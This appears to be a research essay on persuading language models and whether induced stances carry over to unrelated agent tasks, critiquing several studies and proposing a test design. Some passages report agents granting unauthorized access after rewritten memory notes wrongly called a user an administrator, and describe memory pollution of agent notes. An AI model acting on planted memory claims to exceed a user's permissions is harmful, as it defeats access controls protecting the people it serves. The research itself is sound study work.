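Repeated sampling adds information about how firmly a model gives an answer. Suppose one model answers "agree" to a question with probability .90 and another does so with probability .55. If both always give their most likely answer, they look the same. But their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 2.2 and 0.2. An argument that lowers the log-odds by 1 leaves the first model agreeing with probability .77, while the second drops to .31 and now usually disagrees. A researcher who recorded only the most likely answer would see a change only in the second model, although the argument lowered both models' log-odds by the same amount.

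This margin is the nearest counterpart to the accessibility of an attitude, but the resemblance is loose because accessibility concerns whether an evaluation comes to mind unprompted, while the margin describes only responses to a question. For models that reason before answering, the probability has to be estimated from many complete runs, because the reasoning can change the answer.

Researchers can test resistance to persuasion directly. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) had nine models answer factual questions and then face three rounds of misleading argument. GPT-4o did best but kept its correct answer in only 27 percent of cases. This may reflect a general readiness to go along with users rather than weak stances on those particular facts. To measure the strength of one stance, researchers need to compare its resistance with that of the same model's stances on other subjects.

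In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told models what answer they had supposedly given before and what share of their peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 percent of peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when only a minority did. When the question concerned values, a "no" was much easier to change than a "yes". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert take this as a sign that the stability of values depends on the direction of persuasion. A simpler reading is that the model leaned toward "yes" on that question whatever its supposed earlier answer. The "no" came from the prompt, so it may not have reflected any stance the model held.

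Asking a model how certain it is seems a poor way to measure how strong its stance is. People's certainty has a mixed record as a predictor, and the evidence for models is worse. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested six models and found that asking for confidence scores made them easier to persuade. The scores did decline gradually before a model changed its answer, so a fall in stated confidence during a conversation may be a useful warning, even if a single score of 90 percent is little evidence of whether the stance will last.

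### Does written reasoning count as elaboration?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. A model may already be likely to give a particular answer once it has processed the question, and then generate reasons that fit. Counting the relevant thoughts in its reasoning, as psychologists do with the thoughts that people list, may therefore not measure elaboration accurately.

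Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning brings a model's advice closer to its stated values. Models rated ten values for each of several hundred personal dilemmas, then gave advice either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice supported. Agreement between stated values and advice, on a scale where random answers score about .30, changed as follows:

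| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .45 | .42 |
| Llama 3 8B | .48 | .43 |
| Qwen3 8B | .44 | .40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .48 | .50 |

GPT-4o also tended to mention values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then leave them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, the appearance of principled reasoning without matching action. That interpretation goes further than the data, because someone can properly consider a friend's ambition, decide that safety matters more, and then mention only safety in their advice. The models had also rated the values without reasoning, so their advice may have moved away from a hasty first answer. The experiment does show that more written reasoning doesn't automatically tie a model's advice to its stated values, although the elaboration likelihood model might lead us to expect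 that it would.

Psychologists' test of comparing responses to strong and weak arguments is more promising because it doesn't depend on reading anyone's thoughts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found signs that models both scrutinize arguments and rely on cues. When one model tried to persuade another, including the persuader's reasoning in the message raised its success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. But meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could work just as well, so message length was probably a peripheral cue. Models that reasoned before replying were up to 10 points less likely to accept wrong answers to factual questions. Either closer scrutiny of the arguments or a general reluctance to change an answer would produce that result. Comparing responses to strong and weak arguments for the same claim would help to distinguish between these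 explanations.

### Turns are not days

An argument may have less influence on a model after a hundred turns of small talk, because later text competes with it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model has to divide its attention across everything in its context window. This differs from the way a person might forget an argument over a few months.

Even an explicit correction may not remove the influence of earlier text. *Lost with a Map* (2026) used 214 pairs of conversations with each of eight models. Both conversations in a pair contained the same early statement, but in one of them a later message replaced it with new information. The researchers measured the early statement's influence by hiding it from the model. Hiding it had an average effect of 14.7 when the statement was still current and 6.3 when it was out of date, so the obsolete statement kept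 about two fifths of its influence even though the model could read the correction.

For a model, a delay has to mean an event that changes what it can read, such as a new session or a compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Many agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) also save notes for later sessions. If Albarracín and colleagues are right that changes in memory matter and time itself doesn't, researchers should count compactions and saved notes rather than turns or hours.

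### Could a model show a sleeper effect?

A summary could produce a sleeper effect if it kept a claim and dropped the reason to distrust it.

Suppose that each time software rewrites a note, a claim has a 90 percent chance of surviving and the warning attached to it has a 50 percent chance, independently. After k rewrites, the chance that the note contains the claim without the warning is

0.9^k × (1 − 0.5^k).

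The figure rises from 45 percent after one rewrite to 64 percent after three, then falls to 35 percent after ten. This pattern resembles the differential decay that Pratkanis and colleagues proposed for people, although here the warning is deleted outright.

None of this can happen unless the warning works, and with some models it doesn't. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave four models wrong answers from a source described as right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Gemma adopted the wrong answer in 1.3 percent of cases when the source was described as 20 percent reliable, and in 58.6 percent when described as 90 percent reliable. Qwen adopted it in about 27 percent of cases whatever the stated reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two reasoning models moved toward a suggested answer even when told in the prompt that the predictor behind it was never right.

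*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that three Qwen models identified the source with the better record almost every time, but swapping the two sources' records changed the models' choices by no more than 4 percentage points. Failing to notice the better source therefore can't be the whole explanation. A model that ignores a warning from the start can't become more persuaded once the warning is gone.

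*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) comes closest to testing a sleeper effect. An agent had to decide which requests to grant to a user called Alice, who only had permission to view files. Some of the agent's notes wrongly described Alice as an administrator. When a note stated this as fact, all five models granted 81 percent of requests without authorization. When it said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24 and 40 percent.

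Kwon then gave a casual remark about Alice's promotion to mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored notes. Both rewrote it as a plain fact every time. A third system stored the remark word for word. The table shows how often the agent granted unauthorized requests afterwards, even though a label marked the note as unverified in every case:

| Model | Stored word for word | Rewritten by mem0 | Rewritten by LangMem |
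|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 52% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 28% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 32% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72% | 34% | 48% |

For four of the five models, a remark had little effect in its original form but a large effect after rewriting, which roughly resembles a sleeper effect. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, for no obvious reason. Each figure comes from 50 decisions in scenarios Kwon built for the purpose, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

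The parallel with the classic sleeper effect is limited, because that effect depends on people losing track of a distrusted source, while the rewriting mainly removed tentative phrasing. In Kwon's other tests, naming the source made little difference, even when the note falsely credited an official record. The experiment also concerned a fact about Alice and a decision that depended on it, so it doesn't show that a stance on a controversy would behave the same way.

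In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed that claims an agent had read on a simulated social network could get into its saved notes and influence its answers in later sessions. This happened only when someone had asked the agent to save something. Because the claims appeared to have other users' support, the study shows lasting persuasion by seemingly credible sources. There was no discounting cue (a reason to distrust the message) that the agent could later lose.

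Saved notes are unreliable enough that this problem matters outside such experiments. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checked two collections of agents' memories and found that 17 to 21 percent of the memories were not adequately supported by the conversations they came from. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes a remedy, which is to store each claim's source and status separately from its content.

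### When the model writes the argument itself

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapted the essay-writing experiments on cognitive dissonance for GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or on a statistical topic, and then rated Putin on four seven-point scales. The prompt introduced the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay.

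The essays had large effects anyway. In the second study, with 900 runs, half of the prompts simply ordered the model to write a given kind of essay. The others told it that it was free to choose but that one kind would be more useful. Average ratings, in standard deviations across all the runs, were:

| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Statistical topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
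| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap in ratings between the two kinds of Putin essay was 1.76 when the model had no choice and 2.32 when it supposedly had one. Lehr and colleagues accept that favorable text in the context window could by itself produce favorable ratings, but argue that this wouldn't explain why choice increased the effect. Better essays didn't explain the increase either, since it remained after they adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human sense of self.

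About three quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice, so text in the context window could account for most of the result. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues report that the tone of an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings whoever had written it. A person feels no dissonance about somebody else's essay, so dissonance isn't needed to explain that shift. Lehr's team answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had described a resemblance to human behavior, not sentience, and that new data refute the criticism.

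The effect of choice is also weaker evidence for a self than it looks, because text prediction alone could explain it. A person who chose to praise Putin probably likes him more than a person who was told to, so a model trained to continue human text should rate him higher when the essay was written by choice. This explanation is an inference, and neither side's published summary reports a test of it.

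Choice made no significant difference in the large replication in people by Vaidis and colleagues, so GPT-4o's behavior was closer to the textbook account of people than to the results of the largest experiment. GPT-4o may have learned the textbook pattern from its training data, though nothing in the GPT-4o study shows this.

Repeated runs of one model usually vary much less than people with different politics do, so the same shift on the rating scale is a larger effect when measured in standard deviations. The very large effects therefore don't mean that GPT-4o changes its mind more easily than people do. In tests of carryover, having a model write or endorse an argument adds the model's own words to its context window, and these may affect a later task in addition to whatever the persuader wrote. This matters for experiments like those of Jeong and colleagues, in which researchers persuade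 a model and then observe its work.

### How far each parallel holds

| Human concept | Possible counterpart in a model | How far the parallel holds |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | The stance a model gives when asked | Fairly well, but a stance induced in conversation ends with the context |
| Compatibility principle | Questions about the specific task predict it better than broad traits do | Well within one conversation, less reliably across conversations |
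| Stability | Agreement across rewordings and repeated samples | Easy to measure; the link to later behavior is an inference |
| Accessibility | Probability margin between answers | Loosely, since the margin describes only what happens when someone asks |
| Resistance to persuasion | Keeping a stance under counterargument | Closely, if researchers separate it from general compliance |
| Certainty | Confidence the model reports | Poorly for single scores, better for a decline during a conversation |
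| Elaboration | Greater response to strong arguments than to weak ones | Plausibly; written reasoning alone is not enough |
| Forgetting | Loss of text through compaction, saved notes or a new session | Similar results, different cause |
| Sleeper effect | A note that keeps a claim and drops the reason for doubt | Partly shown for hedged claims, not for distrusted sources |
| Cognitive dissonance | Ratings that follow an essay the model wrote | Similar behavior, but text in the context window could explain it |

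## What happened when researchers persuaded models and then watched their behavior?

Jeong and colleagues persuaded a language model to take a position on one subject and then watched it do an unrelated task. None of the experiments on people described above did this. Other researchers have tested parts of the same sequence in models: how easily a model's stance changes, whether its choices on the same subject change with it, and whether a belief trained into the weights affects other tasks.

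### From university tenure to a web search

In each run of Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the agent first read two opposing claims and chose the one it agreed with more. For example, one claim was that university tenure should stay as it is, and the other was that it should be reformed or abolished. The other topics were online privacy, platforms' liability for what users post, geoengineering, and how much risk to accept on the first missions to Mars.

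What came next depended on the condition:

- **No context.** The agent went straight to its task.
- **Neutral context.** The agent received a text of similar length that argued for nothing. One illustration uses a recipe for chocolate chip cookies.
- **Persuasive context.** The agent received a single sentence, at most 28 words long, in favor of the claim it had rejected. Another model wrote the sentence using one of five tactics, such as citing experts or stressing urgency.

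In the neutral and persuasive conditions, the agent then had to say whether it agreed with the target stance, restate that stance in its own words, and name one consideration it would apply if the topic came up again. This commitment step added more text than the persuasive sentence, and the agent wrote that text itself, much as GPT-4o did with its essays about Putin. The researchers then asked for the agent's stance again.

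The task followed in the same conversation. In the coding version, the agent had to solve one of five hard programming problems, revising its program until it passed every test. In the web version, it had to research a topic such as how to help a friend quit smoking, open pages on at least five websites, and write a summary. The researchers logged how long the agent took, how many searches it made, which pages it opened and how much code it changed. They also checked that the claims had almost nothing in common with the tasks, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

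The main experiments used gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

### The neutral text changed behavior too

Jeong and colleagues' headline result is that persuasion made web research take 56 percent longer and cover 16 percent more websites. Coding got faster, with larger revisions. All of these figures compare the persuasive condition with the neutral one. The averages look different once the runs without any context are included:

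| Average per run | No context | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Different pages opened | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Different websites | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding, seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |
| Average size of a code revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

In four of the six rows, the neutral condition is the outlier. Persuaded agents visited about as many websites as agents that had read nothing, and they took about as long to write code. The neutral text made agents faster at web research and much slower at coding. Persuaded agents spent 34 seconds longer on web research than agents given the neutral text. About 22 seconds of that gap arose because neutral runs were shorter than runs without context, and only 13 because persuasive runs were longer.

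A neutral condition is still necessary to separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having a conversation at all. But the comparison shows only that the two conversations had different effects. A cookie recipe and an argument about tenure differ in subject, tone and vocabulary as well as persuasiveness, and any of these could affect how the agent works afterwards.

The effect is smaller when persuaded agents are compared with agents given no context. Persuaded agents took 13 seconds longer (p = .013), made 0.6 more searches (p = .035) and opened 0.6 more pages (p = .018). The difference in time is about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 against the neutral condition. Jeong and colleagues tested seven measures of web research, so a strict correction for the number of tests would require p to be below about .007, and none of the three results would pass. The increases also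 run counter to their own diabetes summary example, in which persuasion led the agent to consult fewer sources.

Another reason for caution is that web research times fell by about 50 seconds when a different model wrote the persuasive sentence. For one tactic, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of a GPT model. With the GPT model's sentences, research took 114 seconds in runs where the agent changed its stance and 104 seconds in runs where it didn't. With Gemini's sentences, it took 67 and 53 seconds. The change of writer may have caused the drop, or something else may have differed between the two batches, such as how quickly websites loaded. Either way, the drop was larger than the whole difference between persuasive and neutral context, and agents given Gemini's sentences took about as long as agents given the neutral text.

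### Did it matter whether the agent changed its mind?

If a new stance caused the change in behavior, the change should appear mainly in runs where the agent adopted the stance. The agent changed its stance in 491 of the 750 persuasive web runs and kept it in 259, but its behavior was nearly the same in both groups. Research took 95 seconds when the agent changed its stance and 98 seconds when it did not. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from about 14 seconds shorter to 8 seconds longer. The agent averaged 3.2 searches when it changed its stance and 3.0 when it did not.

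The persuasive text seems to have had about the same effect whether or not it persuaded the agents, which is probably the most informative result in the experiment. The persuaded and unpersuaded groups weren't randomly assigned, so some other difference between them could be masking an effect of stance. For example, agents may have changed their minds more often on some topics than on others, and those topics may themselves have affected the task. But such a difference would have to cancel the effect of stance almost exactly.

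A smaller version of the experiment used moral judgments about cutting in line at a deli, either to refill a cup of water or to join a spouse who was already ordering. Agents that kept their judgment spent an average of 105 seconds on the later web research, compared with 84 for those that changed it and 87 for those without any context. The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance, since they had only 73 and 47 runs and the experiment used a single task. Taken at face value, the averages would mean that resisting persuasion had more effect than yielding to it.

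The agents' final reports provide some evidence on the other side. Another model graded them from 1 to 5. Reports from agents that had changed their stance scored 0.20 points lower than reports written without context, and reports from agents that had kept their stance scored 0.10 points lower. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion can reduce the quality of an agent's work, but they give no margin of error for these differences. Reports from the neutral condition scored 0.13 points higher than those written without context, although the agents had spent the least time on them and visited the fewest websites.

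### Susceptibility scores that mostly measure the procedure

Jeong and colleagues also asked whether more persuadable agents show larger changes in behavior. They measured susceptibility to persuasion in a separate test with 56 pairs of claims. After the persuasion, the agent answered eight unrelated factual questions and then stated its stance again. Its susceptibility was the share of trials in which it changed its stance and still held the new one after those questions.

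The test included trials that used no persuasion tactic:

| Model | No tactic | Range across the five tactics |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 52% | 63–69% |
| mistral-nemo-12b | 33% | 42–46% |
| llama-3.1-8b | 87% | 66–81% |

The Llama model changed its stance and kept the new one in 87 percent of trials without any persuasion tactic. Every tactic made it less likely to change. Random answering can't explain the 87 percent, because a model that flipped a coin each time would give second and third answers that both differed from the first in only a quarter of trials. Something in the procedure must have pushed the model toward the other claim.

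The commitment step may be responsible, if these trials included it. A compliant model will restate the opposite claim in its own words when asked, and that text is still in the context window when the stance question is repeated. Alternatively, the model may treat a repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the model's 87 percent is weak evidence of how it responds to arguments. The problem is milder for gpt-4.1-nano, but the procedure without a tactic still produced at least three quarters as many lasting changes as the procedure with one.

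The researchers tested whether gpt-4.1-nano's susceptibility predicted how much behavior differed between the persuasive and neutral conditions. They made this comparison across combinations of tactic and persona, a short instruction that describes a working style, such as "polite, structured, and efficient". They found no reliable relationship for any of their 12 measures of coding and web research, and the lowest p-value was .083.

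This result resembles that of the petition experiments, in which effects on people's attitudes didn't predict effects on signing, and it is just as inconclusive. The susceptibility scores for all the combinations ranged from 61 to 75 percent, and the percentages imply 28 trials for each. With so few trials, chance alone could give identical agents scores with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the actual standard deviation was only about 4. The combinations may therefore not have differed in susceptibility, in which case the analysis couldn't have detected a relationship with behavior. Jeong and colleagues warn that the lack of a relationship may not generalize to other agents.

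*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* used a better measurement of stance. It tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. After each of up to four persuasive messages, the researchers asked the question separately and left that exchange out of the conversation so that it could not affect what came later.

The models still changed their answers easily, some much more than others. By the fourth message, plain persuasion had turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 96 percent of questions for Llama 3.2-3B and 28 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Of Llama's changes, 82.5 percent came after the first message. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 switched to a wrong answer on 68 percent of questions, compared with 51 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version.

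A brief instruction to hold on to correct answers under persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60 to 95 percent, averaged over several kinds of persuasion, and Mistral 7B's from 36 to 72 percent. These models evidently could keep their answers, so much of what looks like persuasion may be a default willingness to go along with whoever is talking. If so, there is little reason to expect persuasion to change how a model approaches its next task. This is a conjecture, because the study didn't measure any later behavior, and none of the models tested was at the frontier even at the time.

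### Telling a model what it believes

Jeong and colleagues also ran a version without persuasion. Just before the web task, they told the agent in a prompt that it believed a claim, that it had seen the claim but did not believe it, or that it had formed no belief. Each version had 250 runs.

| Average per run | Belief | Disbelief | No belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Different pages opened | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
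| Different websites | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Agents with a stated belief made fewer searches than those with a stated disbelief (p = .002) and opened fewer pages (p = .008). The number of websites hardly differed.

Besides stating the agent's belief or disbelief, the first two prompts told the agent to act consistently with that stance during the next task, and to let it influence how the agent framed issues and judged what was reasonable. The third told the agent that its neutrality should *not* influence these things. An agent that changes its behavior after such a prompt may be following an instruction, rather than carrying a stance over to an unrelated task without being told to.

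The result also fits poorly with the main experiment, because a stated belief went with less searching and persuasion went with more. If persuasion worked by giving the agent a belief, the two effects should be in the same direction. The content of the claims doesn't explain the difference between belief and disbelief very well either. Disbelieving that platforms should be liable for users' posts is close to believing that they shouldn't be, which is the other claim in the same pair. The wording of the prompts is at least as plausible a cause.

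### Choices on the same subject

A less demanding question is whether a model that changes its stance also acts differently on that same subject. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested this with moral dilemmas and with requests that some models refuse as unsafe. A model gave its initial answers, discussed the case with another model for up to ten rounds, and answered again. In the debates, each model argued for its own side however it liked. In the persuasion condition, one of them used a prescribed technique, such as presenting facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

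| Model | Debate: stance | Debate: behavior | Persuasion with facts: stance | Persuasion with facts: behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 |

The experiment uses the word "behavior" loosely. In one dilemma, street artists want to hold a loud performance without all the necessary permits. The stance question asks whether the city should allow it. The behavior question asks what the model would decide as a city official, and a third model classifies the reply as supporting or opposing the performance. In a study of people, the behavior question would count as a question about intentions. It also comes right after the discussion and concerns the same subject, so the experiment doesn't test spillover.

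Even so, the models often changed only their stance or only their behavior. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behavior in 40.0 percent of cases and its stance in 24.9 percent, so in at least 15 percent of cases it must have changed its behavior without changing its stance. GPT-5 changed its stance without changing its behavior in at least 14 percent of cases.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the discussion. Geng and colleagues' main results don't include a condition in which a model answered the same question twice with no debate in between. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p each time. Two separate answers will then differ with probability

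2p(1 − p).

With p = .72, this is 40 percent, the same as Claude 4 Sonnet's change in behavior. Close calls were probably common, because the researchers chose cases on which different models had disagreed. The behavior question about the performance also allowed a compromise, which the classifying model had to assign to one side or the other.

Their 100-point agreement scale has a related problem. Any movement away from the model's initial side counts as successful persuasion. If a model's ratings vary randomly around 50, a first rating of 70 will tend to be followed by a lower one, and a first rating of 30 by a higher one. Both changes would be recorded as persuasion.

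Noise can't explain all of the change, because behavior changed more often after ten rounds of persuasion than after two, and random variation wouldn't grow with the length of the conversation. A second set of tests offers a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Models read long political texts, seven conservative and seven progressive, then answered survey questions and completed small tasks with software tools. Grok 4's behavior changed in 59 to 70 percent of cases after four of the conservative texts, but in only 10 to 23 percent after the progressive ones. If the lower figures come only from repeating the test, those conservative texts added around 40 percentage points. The progressive texts had less room to change behavior, however, since the models leaned progressive at the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior changed in 23 to 33 percent of cases whichever text it read, as we would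 expect from noise.

The jobs are imperfect measures of political views. In one, the model processes applications at a border checkpoint. When it denied entry to someone with missing documents, the classifying model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although a supporter of open immigration might well apply the same rule.

Part of the reading test comes closer to spillover. The researchers removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question and had the models read what was left. On the ten questions chosen for this test, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its stances after reading the complete conservative texts, and still changed 90 percent after the 200 most relevant sentences were removed. DeepSeek V3.1 changed only 17 percent after the complete texts and 7 percent after the same removal. Grok 4's result suggests that a text may move a model's stance on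 a subject without arguments about that subject. The evidence is limited, because the percentages appear to rest on 30 answers each. Also, a book without its 200 most relevant sentences still makes its author's politics obvious, so a model could infer what the author would think about gun control and answer accordingly.

The choice of persuasion technique affected models' stated stances more than their behavior. Across debate and five techniques, GPT-5 changed its stance in 55 to 73 percent of cases and its behavior in 40 to 44 percent. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the ranges were 15 to 29 percent and 37 to 44 percent. A statistical test of the two models together found a clear effect of technique on stance (p = .004) and no sign of one on behavior (p = .98). Appeals to respected leaders changed Claude's stance least and its behavior most, but this reversal is probably chance, since the behavior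 figures vary no more than we would expect from the number of cases. Choosing the technique with the largest effect on stance would therefore have produced little or no additional change in behavior.

### Transfer through particular words

A text could affect a later task without changing the model's stance, because some of its words may bear on how to do the task. For example, a persuasive sentence that mentions evidence and experts might lead an agent to look for more evidence on the next subject, whatever it concluded about tenure. Jeong and colleagues' similarity check compared the meaning of whole texts, so it could miss such a connection.

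Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, provide some support for this idea, although they studied personas rather than persuasion. They built three text-based investigation games, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. The games shared the same structure and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. Three models played each game with ten different personas, in 1,890 sessions altogether.

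Personas affected how the models played within a game, but little of this carried over to other games. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize personas from behavior in one game. When they applied it to another game, it was right 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The story had more influence than the persona. Models talked more in the medical story, read more in the computer story and ran more tests in the crime story. For these three actions, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona did.

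Some personas did carry over, especially those whose descriptions implied an action available in the games. One described somebody who learns through "conversation and discussion", and the games had an action for talking. Wang and colleagues reworded the same preference in abstract terms, such as "dialogic sense-making". They measured consistency as the average correlation between a persona's behavior in different games, after subtracting what was typical of each game. With the abstract wording, GPT-4o's consistency fell from .22 to .01.

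The researchers describe this as a 95 percent reduction and as evidence that concrete words cause transfer. The drop is statistically significant, but only modestly (p = .034), and the starting value of .22 is within the range that randomly shuffled personas often produced. The abstract version is also full of jargon, so the model may have had trouble understanding it. In a second test, consistency fell from .86 to .37 when the researchers removed the concrete words from a persona that examines every source once. This drop is much larger, but in another analysis in the same paper, the same persona's consistency on GPT-4o is about zero, which makes the .86 hard to interpret.

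If the explanation is right, then in tests of carryover, an argument for online privacy that urges people to "check every source" should affect web research more than one that urges them to "take responsibility", even if both produce the same stance.

### Beliefs trained into the weights

All of these experiments put the text that might influence the model in its context window. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that changed the model's weights instead. They started from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioral therapy. Beck held that a few core beliefs about oneself, such as "I am incapable" or "I am unlovable", shape how a person reacts to events, what they notice and whether they try.

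The researchers fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each model had six versions, trained on reactions from someone who feels worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The events and questions were the same for every version, and the reactions almost never named the belief.

Wu and colleagues then presented new situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and recorded which reply the model rated most probable. They asked about matters the training hadn't covered, such as how the speaker would cope or why something had happened. Before training, models picked the reply for a given belief in 16.7 percent of cases on average, the rate expected by chance. Training on that belief raised the share by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Training shifted models toward the specific belief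 as well as toward its gloomy or cheerful tone. When a trained model chose a reply with the right tone, it chose the one for its own belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

The models were trained with an instruction to answer as an ordinary person talking with a counselor. With no instruction, or with one to be a helpful assistant, they kept 44 to 88 percent of the shift. An argument in a context window, by contrast, would not affect a new conversation.

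The training also affected other tasks. The researchers gave the models factual multiple-choice questions and then added "I don't know" as an option. To hold knowledge constant, they looked only at questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model had answered correctly without the option:

| Model | "I don't know", incapable version | "I don't know", capable version |
|---|---|---|
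| Llama 3.1 8B (three training runs) | 10–13% | 3–4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15% | 4% |

Similarly, models trained on reactions from somebody who feels worthless were 7 to 15 points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues had predicted which pair of beliefs would have the largest effect on each of these tasks, and both predictions held in all five sets of trained models.

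This is stronger evidence of transfer than the web-research experiment. The two versions of each model had equal amounts of training on the same situations, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reactions' content better than comparing an argument with a recipe. Only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies in the training data contained the phrase "I don't know", so the models probably weren't simply copying it. But because each comparison is between two opposite beliefs, we can't tell whether one version became more hesitant, the other less so, or both.

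The beliefs also transferred to only some behaviors. Training on feeling unlovable had no clear effect of its own, and several measures, including stated confidence, changed with negative beliefs in general. Contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted bad deals more often in a negotiation. None of the beliefs affected whether models went along with a user's wrong answer. The effects that did appear were on tasks with an obvious link to the belief. Someone who feels incapable might well say "I don't know", but a person's view on tenure has no obvious bearing on how they would research quitting smoking.

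There is also some doubt about whether the training instilled a belief or a preference for certain kinds of sentence. When the researchers subtracted each reply's probability after a neutral opening with no situation, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. So the model had mostly become more likely to produce such replies in any context. All the behavioral tasks also relied on the probability of prepared answers, and the models didn't write anything or carry out a task over several steps. A general tendency toward self-doubting sentences could also raise the probability of "I don't know", although it wouldn't easily explain why the "incapable" training raised it more than training on the other negative beliefs did.

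Wu and colleagues then put the beliefs in the prompt, either as one sentence, as a description of a person, or as a description with examples. At least one kind of prompt reproduced the behavioral effect of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Whether training or prompting had the larger effect varied. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on "incapable" instead of "capable" reactions raised the probability of giving up on hard problems by 13 points, while a one-sentence statement of the belief raised it by 33. For "I don't know" answers, training had the larger effect, at 7 points compared with 3.

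Context can therefore change a model's behavior on a task the context doesn't mention, at least when it describes the model in a way that is relevant to the task. These prompts directly assigned the model a belief, as Jeong and colleagues' prefilled prompts did, so the result doesn't show that a model would act the same way if someone had persuaded it of the belief through argument. The researchers also didn't test whether a trained belief persists through a long conversation or after the model sees evidence against it.

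## How should a test of carryover in a language model be designed?

None of the experiments above shows that persuading a model to take a position changes its unrelated work because of that position. In a test of this, a user could persuade a model to support or oppose a privacy law, such as one requiring companies to get people's consent before selling their data. The model would then choose sources for a report on treatments for type 2 diabetes.

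The report has to answer ten questions on topics such as side effects and cost. For each question, the model picks one of two saved web pages, one from a government health agency and one from a drug company. Its score is the number of government pages it picks, from 0 to 10. Researchers check beforehand that the two pages in each pair are about equally useful, and that a model with no prior conversation picks each about half the time. The even split matters because a score that starts near 0 or 10 has little room to change in one direction. Because the pages are saved, slow or altered websites can't affect the results.

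Before the first run, the researchers write down their prediction that a model persuaded to support the law will pick more government pages and a model persuaded to oppose it will pick fewer. They expect this because a debate about the law is partly about whether to trust regulators or companies. The prediction may well be wrong, but recording it in advance stops them from looking through a dozen measures afterwards for one that changed.

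### Six ways to begin

Each run starts in one of six ways, chosen at random:

| Condition | What comes before the task | Similar design with people |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Nothing | Groups that got no message in studies of the sleeper effect |
| Matched neutral | A description of the law, without a recommendation | The message about swipe cards in the immigration study |
| Arguments for | Reasons to support the law | Messages for and against coffee |
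| Arguments against | Reasons to oppose the law | Messages for and against coffee |
| Endorsements for | The same description, plus respected supporters | Experiments that compare equal attitude changes |
| Endorsements against | The same description, plus respected opponents | Experiments that compare equal attitude changes |

All the conversations have the same length and number of turns. The neutral one is about the same law as the others and uses much the same vocabulary.

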